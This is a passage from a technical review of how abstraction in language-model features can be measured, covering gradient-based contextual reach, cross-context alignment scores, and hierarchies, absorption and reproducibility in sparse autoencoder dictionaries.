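| Qwen3-8B | 7 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| | 18 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| | 28 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| | 15 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| | 24 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.56 |

The ceiling is the agreement we would expect if FNL didn't depend on the corpus and the rankings differed only because of sampling noise. To estimate it, the team split each feature's texts from a single corpus into two halves and correlated the rankings from the two halves. If this gives reliabilities of $r_1$ and $r_2$ for two corpora, the ceiling for that pair is $\sqrt{r_1 r_2}$. Dividing the observed agreement by the ceiling corrects for unreliability, which raises the agreement in layer 15 of Llama-3-8B from 0.40 to 0.53.

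The corrected agreement is probably slightly too high. The correction uses the reliability of scores from half the texts, but the scores being compared come from all of them and should be more reliable. The usual adjustment, the Spearman–Brown formula, would raise the ceiling in that layer to about 0.86 and lower the corrected agreement to about 0.47.

Lin and colleagues conclude that the ranking keeps most of its attainable agreement in every model, which is a fair description of Gemma and Qwen. In Llama-3-8B, however, the correlation is 0.53, so a feature's rank in one corpus accounts for only about 28 percent of the variation in its rank in another. Stability across corpora was an argument against treating abstraction as a relation between a feature and its context, and that argument is much weaker for Llama-3-8B. The lower correlation could be due to the model or to its dictionary, which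 came from a different research group than Gemma's. The sample leaves out features that are rarely active in one of the three corpora, such as Python-specific features, and FNL might be less stable for those.

### Depth and the length of the window

In Gemma-2-2B, average FNL rises until about layers 13 to 16 of 26 and then levels off. Other Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters show the same pattern on all three corpora. The entropy for a layer's activations as a whole, computed by replacing the single feature in the formula with all of the layer's activations, also follows this pattern. Much of the rise therefore reflects how widely the layer draws on the text, and a feature with an FNL of 4 bits may draw on the text unusually widely for an early layer but not for a late one.

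Experiments that replace words instead of computing gradients also show that later layers depend on more distant text. Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023), in *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows*, swapped one word at a time for a plausible alternative and measured how much GPT-2's activations changed at each later position. In early layers, the effect shrank by a roughly constant proportion with each additional word. In later layers, a component that faded much more slowly had more influence, with its weight rising from 0.11 in layer 1 to 0.27 in layer 11.

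Unlike FNL, abstraction may decline in the later layers. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) looked at the top ten features for each of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads, the components that move information between positions. They informally judged that features became more abstract in the middle layers and less so in the late ones. Theirs was a different model, but the overlap between English and Russian paraphrases also declined after the lower-middle layers.

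Window length matters because a window of $T$ tokens can't give a score above $\log_2 T$. Lin and colleagues tested its effect by varying the window from a few tokens to a few thousand on one educational web document. Scores rose at first and then settled well below the maximum, and the features' scores still differed by several bits. This supports comparing features at a fixed window length, though a single document is limited evidence.

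### The first token

Language models attend heavily to the first token of a text, even when it carries almost no information, a pattern known as an attention sink. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the first token often receives the most attention in 98 percent of the attention heads of widely used models. In *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) also measured gradients of the training loss and found that they were typically 10 to 100 times as large at the first token as at other early tokens.

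FNL uses different gradients, but a similar imbalance in them would sharply lower the score. If the gradients at all 128 positions were equally long, the score would be 7 bits. If the first were 10 times as long as the others, its influence would be 100 times as large and the score would drop to 4.9 bits. If it were 100 times as long, the score would be 0.2 bits, and a feature that depended on the whole text would look like a detector for a single token.

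Lin and colleagues therefore exclude the first position of each window and don't insert the special token that normally marks the beginning of a text. They report that these choices shift the scores but don't change any ordering they rely on, and warn that absolute values are comparable only between studies that use the same convention. Even under one convention, the same score can mean different things in different models. In layer 19 of the DeepSeek model, the token-driven features average 4.38 bits, well above the relative-clause feature in Gemma, so a threshold such as "abstract means above 4 bits" would lack measurement invariance.

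A feature that is active only on the first token of a text scores zero whatever it represents, because it has no earlier text to depend on. This matters for the features that Lin and colleagues examined in a defence against jailbreaks.

### What a gradient can miss

A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, but nobody can change a word by a tiny amount. The two effects can differ greatly if the activation has levelled off. As an illustration, let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be 1 when words A and B are fully present and 0 when they are absent, and let the activation be

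$$z = \tanh(3x_A) + 0.1\,x_B$$

Removing A lowers the activation by 0.995, while removing B lowers it by only 0.1. But with both words present, the curve for A is almost flat, with a gradient of 0.03 compared with 0.1 for B, so after squaring, A gets only 8 percent of the influence. Under FNL, the feature would appear to depend mainly on B, even though removing A lowers the activation far more.

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) proves a general version of this point for the probability of the next token. Where the function curves, the error of a prediction from gradients alone grows with the square of the size of the change to the input, and removing a token is a large change. One could measure how much this distorts FNL in practice by adapting infidelity, a standard check described in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026). It uses the gradients to predict how the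 output will change under a set of perturbations and averages the squared errors.

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes other ways to measure influence, which include averaging gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one, masking tokens, and replacing them with plausible alternatives. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) cut off the earlier text and compared GPT-2 Small's activations on the last few tokens alone with its activations on full texts. These methods test larger changes than FNL does, but they require many more runs of the model. FNL needs only one backward pass per text, which makes it practical for a whole dictionary. A text with words missing may also be unlike anything the model saw in training.

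The alternatives that Lin and colleagues leave to future work mostly concern the steps after computing the gradients. One could turn influences into shares with a softmax, or replace Shannon entropy with a Rényi entropy or the inverse participation ratio, which is based on the sum of the squared shares. The choice could change how features rank. Suppose one feature gets half its influence from a single position and the rest evenly from 64 others, while a second depends equally on eight positions. FNL gives the first feature 4 bits and the second 3. One divided by the sum of the squared shares is about 3.9 for the first and 8 for the second, which reverses their order.

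### Is contextual reach abstraction?

More abstract features might depend on more of the preceding text, because a word can be recognized on the spot, whereas a theme or an attitude has to be inferred from several pieces of evidence. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) gives this some support from images. It studied features that activate in a different part of the image from whatever caused the activation. One, labelled "Despair", depended on both spilled pills and a frowning face. Features of this kind were rare in early layers but reached about 14 percent in layer 22, where many represented abstract combinations. However, these results come from inspecting 100 features per layer by hand, and the few early examples were all tied to a special position that summarizes the image.

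A feature can also draw on a lot of text without standing for anything conceptual. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes neurons that are active on French text, Go code, and US patent documents. Almost every word of a French page is evidence that it is in French, so a detector could easily depend on dozens of positions and get a high FNL. It could also get a low FNL, because the French neuron is active on French names in other languages too, which suggests that a single distinctive word can be enough. Either score would reflect how the evidence is distributed, since French is equally abstract in both cases.

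Kissane and colleagues found features that predict a repeated phrase. If "black" and "board" appeared together earlier, one such feature becomes active when "black" appears again, because "board" is likely to follow. This task concerns particular tokens, however far back the first "blackboard" was. FNL would probably handle it well, since equal influence from the three relevant tokens would give only 1.6 bits. A measure based on distance would do worse. Another feature from the same study indicates that a text is about pets. It presumably depends on a wide stretch of the preceding text, even though pets are a concrete subject.

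Reach also differs from how long a feature stays active. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that many features' past activations help predict their present ones, but that the strength and duration of this effect vary by feature. A feature that stayed active for a whole paragraph because of one word at the start would be persistent but have low FNL.

Sentence boundaries also affect how much of the preceding text a model uses. Skrill and Norman-Haignere removed punctuation and capitals from sequences of sentences and found that in later layers a word's influence still dropped at the boundary between sentences. Liu and Ding, in *Information Integration in Large Language Models is Gated by Linguistic Structural Markers*, found that models' predictions depend mainly on words in the same sentence or clause. A feature that drew equally on every token of the current sentence, and on nothing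 else, would score 3 bits in sentences of eight tokens and 5 bits in sentences of 32, even though its meaning would be the same in both.

The architecture lets a model draw on a whole text even without training. Skrill and Norman-Haignere found that in a GPT-2 with random weights, swapping a word had about the same effect at every distance, apart from a larger effect at the word's own position. Training made early layers concentrate on nearby words, and later layers less so, which means the increase in reach with depth is learned. Heap and colleagues found that features from random models respond mostly to one or a few tokens. Computing FNL for such features would show whether it counts the diffuse influence of words in an untrained model as abstraction.

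The opposite problem is that a single word can name a highly abstract idea. In Lin and colleagues' list, a feature labelled as the concept of "best" or "optimal" scores 1.53 bits, while one labelled as medical procedures and their effectiveness scores 5.30, though most people would call an operation more concrete than optimality. Lin and colleagues could reply, as they do for "beauty", that the low-scoring feature probably detects a word and that its label makes it sound like an idea. They may well be right, since this kind of mislabelling is common.

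But if low FNL is always a reason to reject an abstract label, no feature could ever count as evidence against the measure. A separate test is needed to show whether the "best" feature responds to the idea, such as checking whether it is active on "nobody has ever made a finer violin". If it is active there and its FNL is still low, the feature is abstract despite its short contextual reach.

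## Can abstraction be measured as the agreement of a direction across contexts?

Checking whether the "best" feature is active on praise for a violin tests one feature in one new setting. Cross-context alignment is a more systematic version of this test, but it applies to a distinction, such as better versus worse, instead of a feature. In language models' word representations, for example, the step from "queen" to "king" is roughly parallel to the step from "woman" to "man". One direction therefore encodes gender for both royalty and commoners, and neuroscientists would call this format abstract.

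### Information that a decoder can read but not reuse

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, trained two monkeys to respond to four images by either releasing a button or continuing to hold it. After 50 to 70 trials, the correct action for every image reversed without warning. Once the monkeys had discovered the reversal with one image, they did better than chance on their first attempt at the others. They had evidently learned that there were two sets of rules, which the team calls contexts.

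The team recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two parts of the prefrontal cortex, and trained a linear decoder, a simple classifier, to identify the current context from their activity. Successful decoding is weak evidence of abstraction. The task had eight types of trial, and if each type produces its own random pattern in enough neurons, a linear decoder can separate any four types from the other four, even if the types in each group have nothing in common.

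Cross-condition generalization performance is a stricter test. The researchers train the decoder on some types of trial and test it on others. For example, they might train it to tell the contexts apart on rewarded trials, then test it on unrewarded ones. If the patterns are random, its accuracy falls to about 50 percent.

The parallelism score measures the geometry directly. The researchers pair each type of trial in one context with a type in the other and subtract one type's average activity from the other's. The score is the average cosine between the four resulting directions. Nobody knows in advance which pairing is right, so the researchers try all 24 ways of pairing the types and keep the highest score.

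In the second after an image appeared, a decoder could read the context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90 percent accuracy, but cross-condition generalization was at chance. Ordinary decoding had missed that the context was not in an abstract format there. Just before the image appeared, the context was in an abstract format in all three areas.

Cross-condition generalization also fell by 7 to 11 percentage points on trials where the monkey went on to make a mistake. Ordinary decoding fell by 5 to 7 points, which is not much less, but its estimates were about three times as uncertain and the change wasn't significant. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about whether the format of the information matters more for behaviour than its presence.

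### From a cosine to an error rate

The abstraction score $\alpha$ that Yang and colleagues use is the parallelism score for a single pair of directions, such as those for shape among red things and among blue things. They show how it affects a probe, which is a linear classifier that researchers train on a network's activations. If a probe learns shape from red examples, its error rate on blue ones is approximately

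$$P_{\text{error}} \approx \Phi\left(-\alpha\,\frac{\|\mathbf{u}\|}{2\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{u}$ is the difference between the average activations for blue squares and blue circles, $\sigma$ is the spread of blue examples of the same shape along the probe's direction, and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$. Suppose $\|\mathbf{u}\|/2\sigma$ is 2, so each shape's average is two standard deviations from the midpoint between them. With $\alpha = 1$ the probe gets about 2 percent of blue examples wrong, and with $\alpha = 0.6$ about 12 percent. At 0 it gets 50 percent wrong, which is chance. At −0.6 it gets 88 percent wrong, because the direction that points towards squares among red examples points largely towards circles among blue ones.

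A simple arrangement can produce a score of 0.6. The shape direction for each colour is the sum of a part that is the same for both colours and a part that reverses when the colour changes. If the two parts are perpendicular and the reversing part is half as long as the shared one, then $\alpha = (1 - 0.25)/(1 + 0.25) = 0.6$.

A high score doesn't guarantee a low error rate, though. The cosine ignores length, so $\alpha$ can be 1 even if blue squares and circles are ten times closer together than in the example. The error rate would then be about 42 percent. Bernardi and colleagues give the same warning about the parallelism score, which also ignores the shape of the noise.

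The formula also assumes that the probe's threshold has been moved to the midpoint of the blue examples. Without this adjustment, a probe can fail because colour itself shifts the activations along the shape direction. If blue things lie two standard deviations further towards "square" than red things, the probe classifies half the blue circles as squares, and the overall error rate is about 25 percent even though $\alpha = 1$. Ruling this out also requires checking that the shape and colour directions are perpendicular, a property known as factorization.

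### Why some distinctions become aligned

The outputs a network is trained to produce strongly affect which distinctions it represents abstractly. Bernardi and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits from 1 to 8 to report whether each digit was odd or even and whether it was greater than 4. There are 35 ways to divide eight digits into two groups of four. A decoder could read all 35 from the last hidden layer, but only the two that the network had to report showed significant cross-condition generalization.

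Yang and colleagues provide a theory of how this happens. Most of their exact results are for linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies and adds. They assume two binary concepts, symmetrical data, and an output layer that is always optimal for the current hidden layer. In this setting, training on simple labels for shape and colour eventually produces perfect abstraction. Training to predict the next token may not, because the same context can have many continuations.

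During training, $\alpha$ can also overshoot its final value before settling. This happens if the shared part of the shape direction dominates in the data and $\alpha$ starts below its final value. The smaller the network's initial weights, the higher the peak and the longer $\alpha$ stays near it. With very small initial weights, abstraction can look perfect for an entire training run, even though it would eventually decline. Two networks with the same architecture and data can therefore have different scores because they were initialized differently.

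For a linear network with $L$ hidden layers that grow in a balanced way, the final score in the last hidden layer obeys

$$\operatorname{arctanh}\alpha_{\text{final}} = \frac{1}{L+1}\operatorname{arctanh}\alpha_{\text{input}} + \frac{L}{L+1}\operatorname{arctanh}\alpha_{\text{target}}$$

The function arctanh stretches the scale near 1 and −1. If shape has a score of 0.2 in the inputs and 0.8 in the targets, one hidden layer gives 0.57 and six give 0.75. If we swap the inputs and targets, one layer still gives 0.57, but six give only 0.32. Adding layers moves the score closer to that of the targets, which raises it only if the targets are more abstract than the inputs. This is another reason not to treat depth as a general indicator of abstraction.

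Most real networks also apply a nonlinear function such as ReLU between layers. For infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer, the team proved that applying ReLU, its leaky variants, or one S-shaped function never increases the size of $\alpha$ and generally reduces it. With ReLU, the final score also depends more on the inputs and less on the targets, so simple labels no longer guarantee perfect abstraction.

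Larger networks fit several of these predictions. In small image networks trained on pictures of red and blue cubes and spheres, the final score rose with depth and the peak score fell as the initial weights got larger. In DINOv3, a large image model from Meta, the score for shape rose from layer to layer. Switching off the nonlinear function in one layer at a time raised or preserved the score in every layer.

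The team also tested Gemma 4 E2B, a small language model from Google, on 18 distinctions between languages, such as English versus Spanish. Each distinction had 80 word pairs, such as "water" and "agua". Switching off the last layer's nonlinear function raised the average score from 0.207 to 0.242, and the score rose for all 18 distinctions. The average accuracy of probes on word pairs they hadn't seen rose from 94.4 to 95.3 percent. The theorem compares activations immediately before and after the nonlinear function, but these experiments removed that function and measured the layer's combined output, so they support the practical prediction better than the theorem itself.

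The score is only about 0.2 despite 94 percent accuracy, probably because the team computed $\alpha$ differently for Gemma, by comparing individual word pairs instead of averages over many examples. Anything peculiar to one pair lowers such a score but largely cancels out in a probe trained on 40 pairs. If these peculiarities are unrelated and equally large, averaging 40 differences whose typical cosine with one another is 0.207 gives a direction that has a cosine of about 0.96 with the shared one. A score of 0.2 therefore means something very different for word pairs than for average shapes.

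### Reversal learning in language models

In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang turned the reversal task into text. Each line of the prompt contains one of four nonsense words, such as "baf", the correct response (left or right) and a payoff. The correct responses to all four words reverse at unannounced points. A model that learns each word separately has to relearn all four, while a model that infers the reversal from one word can respond correctly to the other three.

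The team ran 30 sessions with each of 11 Llama and Qwen models, which have 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. A session counted as showing inference if the model was right significantly more than half the time on the first new word after the one that revealed the switch. The next table compares how these models encode the context and the identity of the word, averaged over pairs of words.

| Variable | Sessions | Ordinary decoding | Cross-condition generalization | Parallelism |
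|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | without inference | 0.788 | 0.754 | 0.407 |
| Context | with inference | 0.862 | 0.850 | 0.495 |
| Word identity | without inference | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.954 |
| Word identity | with inference | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.966 |

In sessions with inference, the models represented context in a more abstract format, most clearly in the higher layers. But ordinary decoding of context also improved in these sessions, so the models held more readable information about it too. Some of the difference could be between models instead of between sessions, because larger models showed inference more often and their contexts were easier to decode. The sessions were also sorted roughly, because a session with 15 switches needs 12 correct responses to reach significance, and one with 11 goes into the group without inference.

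Correlations like these can't show whether the format helps, so Zeng and Wang also fine-tuned the models on the text of other sessions with different nonsense words. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2 to 76.1 percent, and the parallelism score for context rose from 0.481 to 0.638. Fine-tuning therefore produced a more abstract format, but the format could be a by-product of whatever improved the models' performance.

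In the more informative reverse intervention, the team trained the models only to make certain directions parallel, such as those that separate the two contexts under different responses and payoffs, without training them to predict text. The share of sessions with inference rose to 43.2 percent, 2.7 times the original figure. Accuracy on the first new word rose by 21 percentage points when the training targeted the higher layers, and by a non-significant 5 points when it targeted the lower layers.

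This is the best evidence that an abstract format contributes to inference in language models, but the models may have benefited from information about the hidden rule rather than from the parallel directions themselves. The training procedure needs the true context, response and payoff of every trial to determine which directions to align. A useful control would use the same labels to make the context easier to decode without making its directions parallel.

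An abstract format isn't strictly necessary for inference. Bernardi and colleagues point out that an animal could instead use a large look-up table of all possible sequences of trials. A low score therefore doesn't show that a system can't make inferences.

### Concrete content in an abstract format

None of these measures depends on what a distinction is about. If a network separates red from blue along the same direction for squares, circles, cars and flowers, the colour distinction gets a perfect score, although colour is plainly visible. A network might also use one direction to separate just from unjust court verdicts and a different one to separate just from unjust divisions of a cake. Justice would then get a low score, although it would be no less abstract in the ordinary sense.

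The experiments contain cases of this kind. In the table above, the variable in the most abstract format is which string of letters the model has just read, not the hidden context. In Gemma 4, the team tested distinctions between languages, so a high score there would mean that the model consistently encodes a difference in surface form. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* reports a similar result for visible shapes. As the animals learned a task, the format became more abstract even though the shapes stayed just as visible. The correlation between neurons' preferences for shape in two sets of stimuli rose from 0.15 to 0.48, while ordinary decoding of shape didn't change.

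An abstract format and abstract reasoning are different things, though the shared word makes this easy to overlook. *The shape of our thoughts* presents the hypothesis that abstract reasoning depends on geometrical properties such as parallelism. There would be nothing to test if "abstract" meant the same thing in both cases.

The score is also hard to apply to a single SAE feature, because it compares two directions and a feature has only one. If a network encodes shape differently for red and blue objects, an SAE might learn one feature for red squares and another for blue squares. The lack of abstraction would then show up in how the two features relate, and neither feature would have a low score of its own.

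Even for a single distinction, the score depends on the choice of contexts. Shape could have a score of 1 across colours and 0 across sizes. Averaging over many contexts would give a single number, but someone would have to decide which contexts to include and how to weight them. The dependence on context is useful when the score serves a specific purpose. A team that wants to use a deception probe on a new kind of conversation needs to know how well the probe transfers to that kind of conversation, rather than how abstract it is in general.

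Cross-context alignment is therefore better regarded as a separate property from concreteness, generality and contextual reach than as another way to measure them. It is most similar to surface invariance, because contexts can differ in language and wording, but a feature can have one property without the other. For example, if switching Serbian from Latin to Cyrillic script shortened the difference vector between two meanings without changing its direction, $\alpha$ would remain 1, but a feature for one of the meanings might fall below its activation threshold.

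Researchers could get closer to scoring individual features by using the feature itself as the probe. They would choose a distinction, such as faulty versus correct text, and measure how well the feature's activation separates the two in several contexts, using the same threshold in each. Anthropic's code-error feature would probably separate them well across programming languages but poorly in prose. Reporting the results for each context separately would be more useful than averaging them.

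## Is a more general feature a more abstract one?

Anthropic's code-error feature responds to misspelt variables, division by zero and invalid inputs. Many researchers would call a feature for division by zero alone less abstract because it is narrower. In this sense, "abstract" means "general". Psychologists measure how general a word is by looking it up in a taxonomy. Features have no ready-made taxonomy, but researchers can try to build one from the features' activations.

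### Parents and children

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) calls one feature the parent of another if it is active whenever the other is. A feature for animals should be the parent of a feature for dogs, because every mention of a dog is a mention of an animal but not vice versa.

One could then score a feature's generality by counting its children or by measuring how often it is active. Suppose that in a text of a million tokens, 10,000 refer to animals, and 3,000 of those refer to dogs. The animal feature is active on 1 percent of tokens and the dog feature on 0.3 percent. Taking $-\log_2$ of these shares gives a specificity of 6.6 bits for "animal" and 8.4 bits for "dog". This applies Iliev and Axelrod's idea to tokens instead of the nodes of a tree.

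Frequency is a crude measure of generality, though. The dog feature would score far higher in a veterinary journal than in a legal archive, and a feature for commas would score higher than the animal feature in almost any text. Parenthood avoids these problems, but it only orders features that are nested.

Even among nested features, the more general one isn't always more abstract in other senses. A feature for words that start with S is the parent of a feature for the word "short". The parent covers far more words, but it responds only to spelling. The feature for "short" might stay active when the text changes to the German "kurz", but the parent can't, so the more general feature can be less invariant to surface form.

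### What larger dictionaries change

When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same network, several narrower features often replace a broad one. This is called feature splitting, and the San Francisco feature that became eleven is an example. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) mentions an earlier example, a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger dictionary, that feature split into features for letters, digits and encoded text.

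Larger dictionaries also contain features with no counterpart in smaller ones. Leask and colleagues inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and checked whether the reconstruction improved. It improves when the feature adds information and worsens when the smaller dictionary already represented it. The similarity between a feature's direction and those in the smaller dictionary predicted the result fairly well. By that criterion, 657 of the 1,536 features in one GPT-2 dictionary, including one for the phrase "make sure", were missing from a dictionary half the size.

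A larger dictionary may also merge features. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, six features can describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. With nine features, one for each combination, only one is active at a time, so the sparsity penalty favours the nine. A "blue square" feature then has two possible parents, "blue" and "square", and the number of levels above it is ambiguous.

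Leask and colleagues took such combinations apart by training a second SAE on the directions of 49,152 GPT-2 features, which described each direction as a sum of about four components from a set of 2,304. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into components for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only the labels of a feature's components picked the right feature from five options 73 percent of the time, so the components are informative. But they explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, and the decomposition placed scientists and words starting with E at the same level.

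### Why a parent can be inactive when its child is active

Ideally, the word "short" would activate both the feature for the letter S and the feature for the word, but the SAE's training penalty discourages this. Suppose the network represents the initial S with a direction $\mathbf{p}$ and everything else about the word with a direction $\mathbf{c}$, both of length 1 and perpendicular. The activations on "short" are then $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$. Two features with these directions reconstruct the activations perfectly, at a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single feature that points along $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$ also reconstructs them perfectly, at a penalty of only $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda$, or about $1.41\lambda$. Training therefore favors what Chanin and colleagues call absorption, in which the "short" feature includes the letter S and the letter feature is active on S-words other than "short".

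They first produced it with artificial data containing four features. One was active in 25 percent of examples and the others in 5 percent each. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made one of the rarer features occur only together with the common one. The SAE learned a parent feature that was inactive whenever its child was active, which would lower the parent's frequency from 25 to 20 percent. Because the two learned features were never active together, the first was no longer a parent by the definition above.

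The team trained a linear classifier to read a word's first letter from Gemma-2-2B's activations, then looked for the most similar SAE feature. A feature in layer 3 identified words starting with S fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 would mean no false positives or false negatives. On "short", the classifier detected the S, but this letter feature was inactive and a feature for the word "short" was active instead. The word feature's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the classifier's as the letter feature's was, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of the S direction as the letter feature does when active. Removing the word feature badly damaged the model's ability to name the first letter, but had little effect if the researchers first took the S component out of the feature's direction.

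Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and more of it in larger or sparser dictionaries. This complicates the search for false negatives. An animal feature may be inactive on a paragraph about dogs because a dog feature has absorbed that part of its meaning. Absorption could also explain some of the false negatives that Ma and colleagues found for reasoning features.

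The table continues the invented animal example. The network and the text are the same in every row.

| Dictionary | Tokens that activate "animal" | Specificity of "animal" | Children of "animal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Animal" only | 10,000 | 6.6 bits | 0 |
| "Animal", "dog" and "cat" | 10,000 | 6.6 bits | 2 |
| The same three, with absorption | 5,000 | 7.6 bits | 0 |
| One feature per species | no such feature | none | none |

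If generality is measured by counting a feature's children, "animal" becomes more general once the dictionary is large enough to include features for dogs and cats. Absorption then makes "animal" less general by both measures, and complete splitting leaves no "animal" feature to score.

### Dictionaries with built-in levels

Several research groups have changed the training so that broad features survive. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, like Russian dolls. Training minimizes the sum of their reconstruction errors:

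$$\sum_{m \in M} \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m\|^2$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features alone. In the main experiments $M$ contained five sizes, from 2,048 to 65,536. If the letter feature is among the first 2,048 and the "short" feature comes later, the smallest dictionary has to reconstruct "short" without the "short" feature. Its reconstruction is better when the letter feature is active, which removes most of the incentive for absorption.

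The method works well on the first-letter test. With 40 active features per token in Gemma-2-2B, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard design. One feature per letter was enough instead of three. The drawbacks were modest: the reconstruction explained 70 percent of the variance instead of 72, and training took about 50 percent longer. In a small model trained on children's stories, a standard dictionary's feature for female words was inactive on the name "Lily". The nested dictionary had a "Lily" feature as well as a feature for female names that had no such gaps. But most of the evidence on absorption concerns spelling, and the larger experiments used mostly one model.

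Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build the hierarchy into the SAE. Each broad feature has its own small SAE for narrower features, which runs only when the broad feature is active. A "corgi" feature can therefore be active only if "dog" is, and it needs to represent only what distinguishes corgis from other dogs. On Gemma-2-2B, this design reconstructed activations better than a standard SAE, and its features were at least as interpretable.

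*SAE++* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains two SAEs together, so each can influence the other. The first learns features from the activations of a model that processes images and text, and the second learns broader features from the directions of the first SAE's features. For example, the second SAE grouped features for trucks and jeeps under one for vehicles.

The team scores a parent by how similar its children are. For each child $u$, they average the embeddings of images, which are numerical summaries from a separate network, giving more weight to images that activate the child strongly. If this average is $\mathbf{R}_u$ and the parent has $m$ children, its coherence is the mean cosine over all pairs of children:

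$$\frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{u<v} \frac{\mathbf{R}_u \cdot \mathbf{R}_v}{\|\mathbf{R}_u\|\,\|\mathbf{R}_v\|}$$

Three children with pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would give their parent a coherence of 0.8. The new design had the highest average coherence in all twelve combinations of model and image collection. Its smallest lead over Matryoshka SAEs was 0.983 to 0.978, on images of colours, and its largest was 0.980 to 0.461, on photographs of everyday scenes. Both results are for Alibaba's Qwen3-VL.

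But a high coherence score doesn't show that a parent feature is general. A parent whose children are two nearly identical truck features scores close to 1, while an animal feature with children for horses and octopuses would score lower because it is broader. In three of the twelve combinations, the median coherence rounds to 1.000, so at least half of the parents there had children that were nearly identical by this measure.

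The steering results are more informative. Zhao and colleagues tried to make a concept appear in the model's descriptions of images by raising all the features under one parent. This succeeded 71 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the best single feature and 41 percent for matched groups from a Matryoshka SAE. Grouping features under a parent is evidently useful for controlling a model, whether or not the model itself organizes concepts this way.

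### Is a level imposed by training a level discovered?

A Matryoshka SAE has a first 2,048 features regardless of the network it is trained on. In Muchane and colleagues' design, a child feature can't be active without its parent, so their being active together isn't evidence of a hierarchy in the network. One of their broad features represents marriage and has children for divorce and engagement. Neither is a kind of marriage the way a dog is a kind of animal, so the feature seems to group related subjects.

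Reconstruction can't determine which levels are real. If the network's activations are either $\mathbf{p}$ alone or $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$, a dictionary with the directions $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{c}$ fits them perfectly, and so does one with $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$. The usual sparsity penalty favours the second dictionary, and nesting favours the first. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the related point that, without additional assumptions, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate features that always occur together. Nesting is one such assumption. Bussmann and colleagues showed that it recovers the right features from artificial data, but they had built that data from features arranged in a tree.

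Evidence from outside the dictionary can help. Chanin and colleagues detected the letter S in "short" with a classifier, without using an SAE, and their removal experiment showed that the model relied on it. So a dictionary that keeps the letter feature active on "short" is closer to what the network does. The same two steps could test whether a model's representation of dogs contains a direction for animals that the model uses.

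The evidence from the cascaded design is mixed. On one image collection, clustering the features of a lower-level dictionary after training gave an average coherence of 0.70. Much of the grouping was therefore available without an upper level. Full joint training of the two levels raised coherence to 0.78, while restricting the training signals between them gave 0.71 or 0.63, depending on the restriction. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the upper level should shape the lower one. That is good advice for anyone who wants coherent groups, but it also means some of the coherence comes from the training.

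### Would a second dictionary contain the same features?

If SAEs discovered a network's features, repeating the training should give roughly the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed that sets an SAE's initial weights. They paired the features of two dictionaries one to one, maximizing their similarity, once using the encoder and once using the decoder. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

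Two dictionaries of about 32,000 features for Pythia-160M shared only 42 percent of their features, and dictionaries of 131,000 for Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent. In the Pythia experiments, larger dictionaries overlapped less. Among nine dictionaries for the same layer, about 35 percent of a dictionary's features had no match in any of the other eight. Many unshared features still had labels that predicted their activations well, so an accurate label doesn't mean the feature would appear in another dictionary.

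Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection for Gemma 2 models, started from the same random seed. Comparing those SAEs may therefore make their features look more reproducible than they are.

A larger study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), had somewhat better results. It trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and called a feature stable if at least 95 percent of the other SAEs contained a similar direction, and unstable if at most 5 percent did. In the main experiment, about 52 percent of features were stable and 10 percent unstable. This criterion is more lenient than Paulo and Belrose's because it compares only the decoders. Stability also varied with the type of SAE, as the table shows for types with about 60 active features per token.

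| How the SAE limits activity | Stable | Unstable | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on activity (ReLU) | 81.0% | 0.3% | 83.3% |
| Several fixed limits at once (HierarchicalTopK) | 71.6% | 2.8% | 87.6% |
| Learned threshold for each feature (JumpReLU) | 62.0% | 3.4% | 88.4% |
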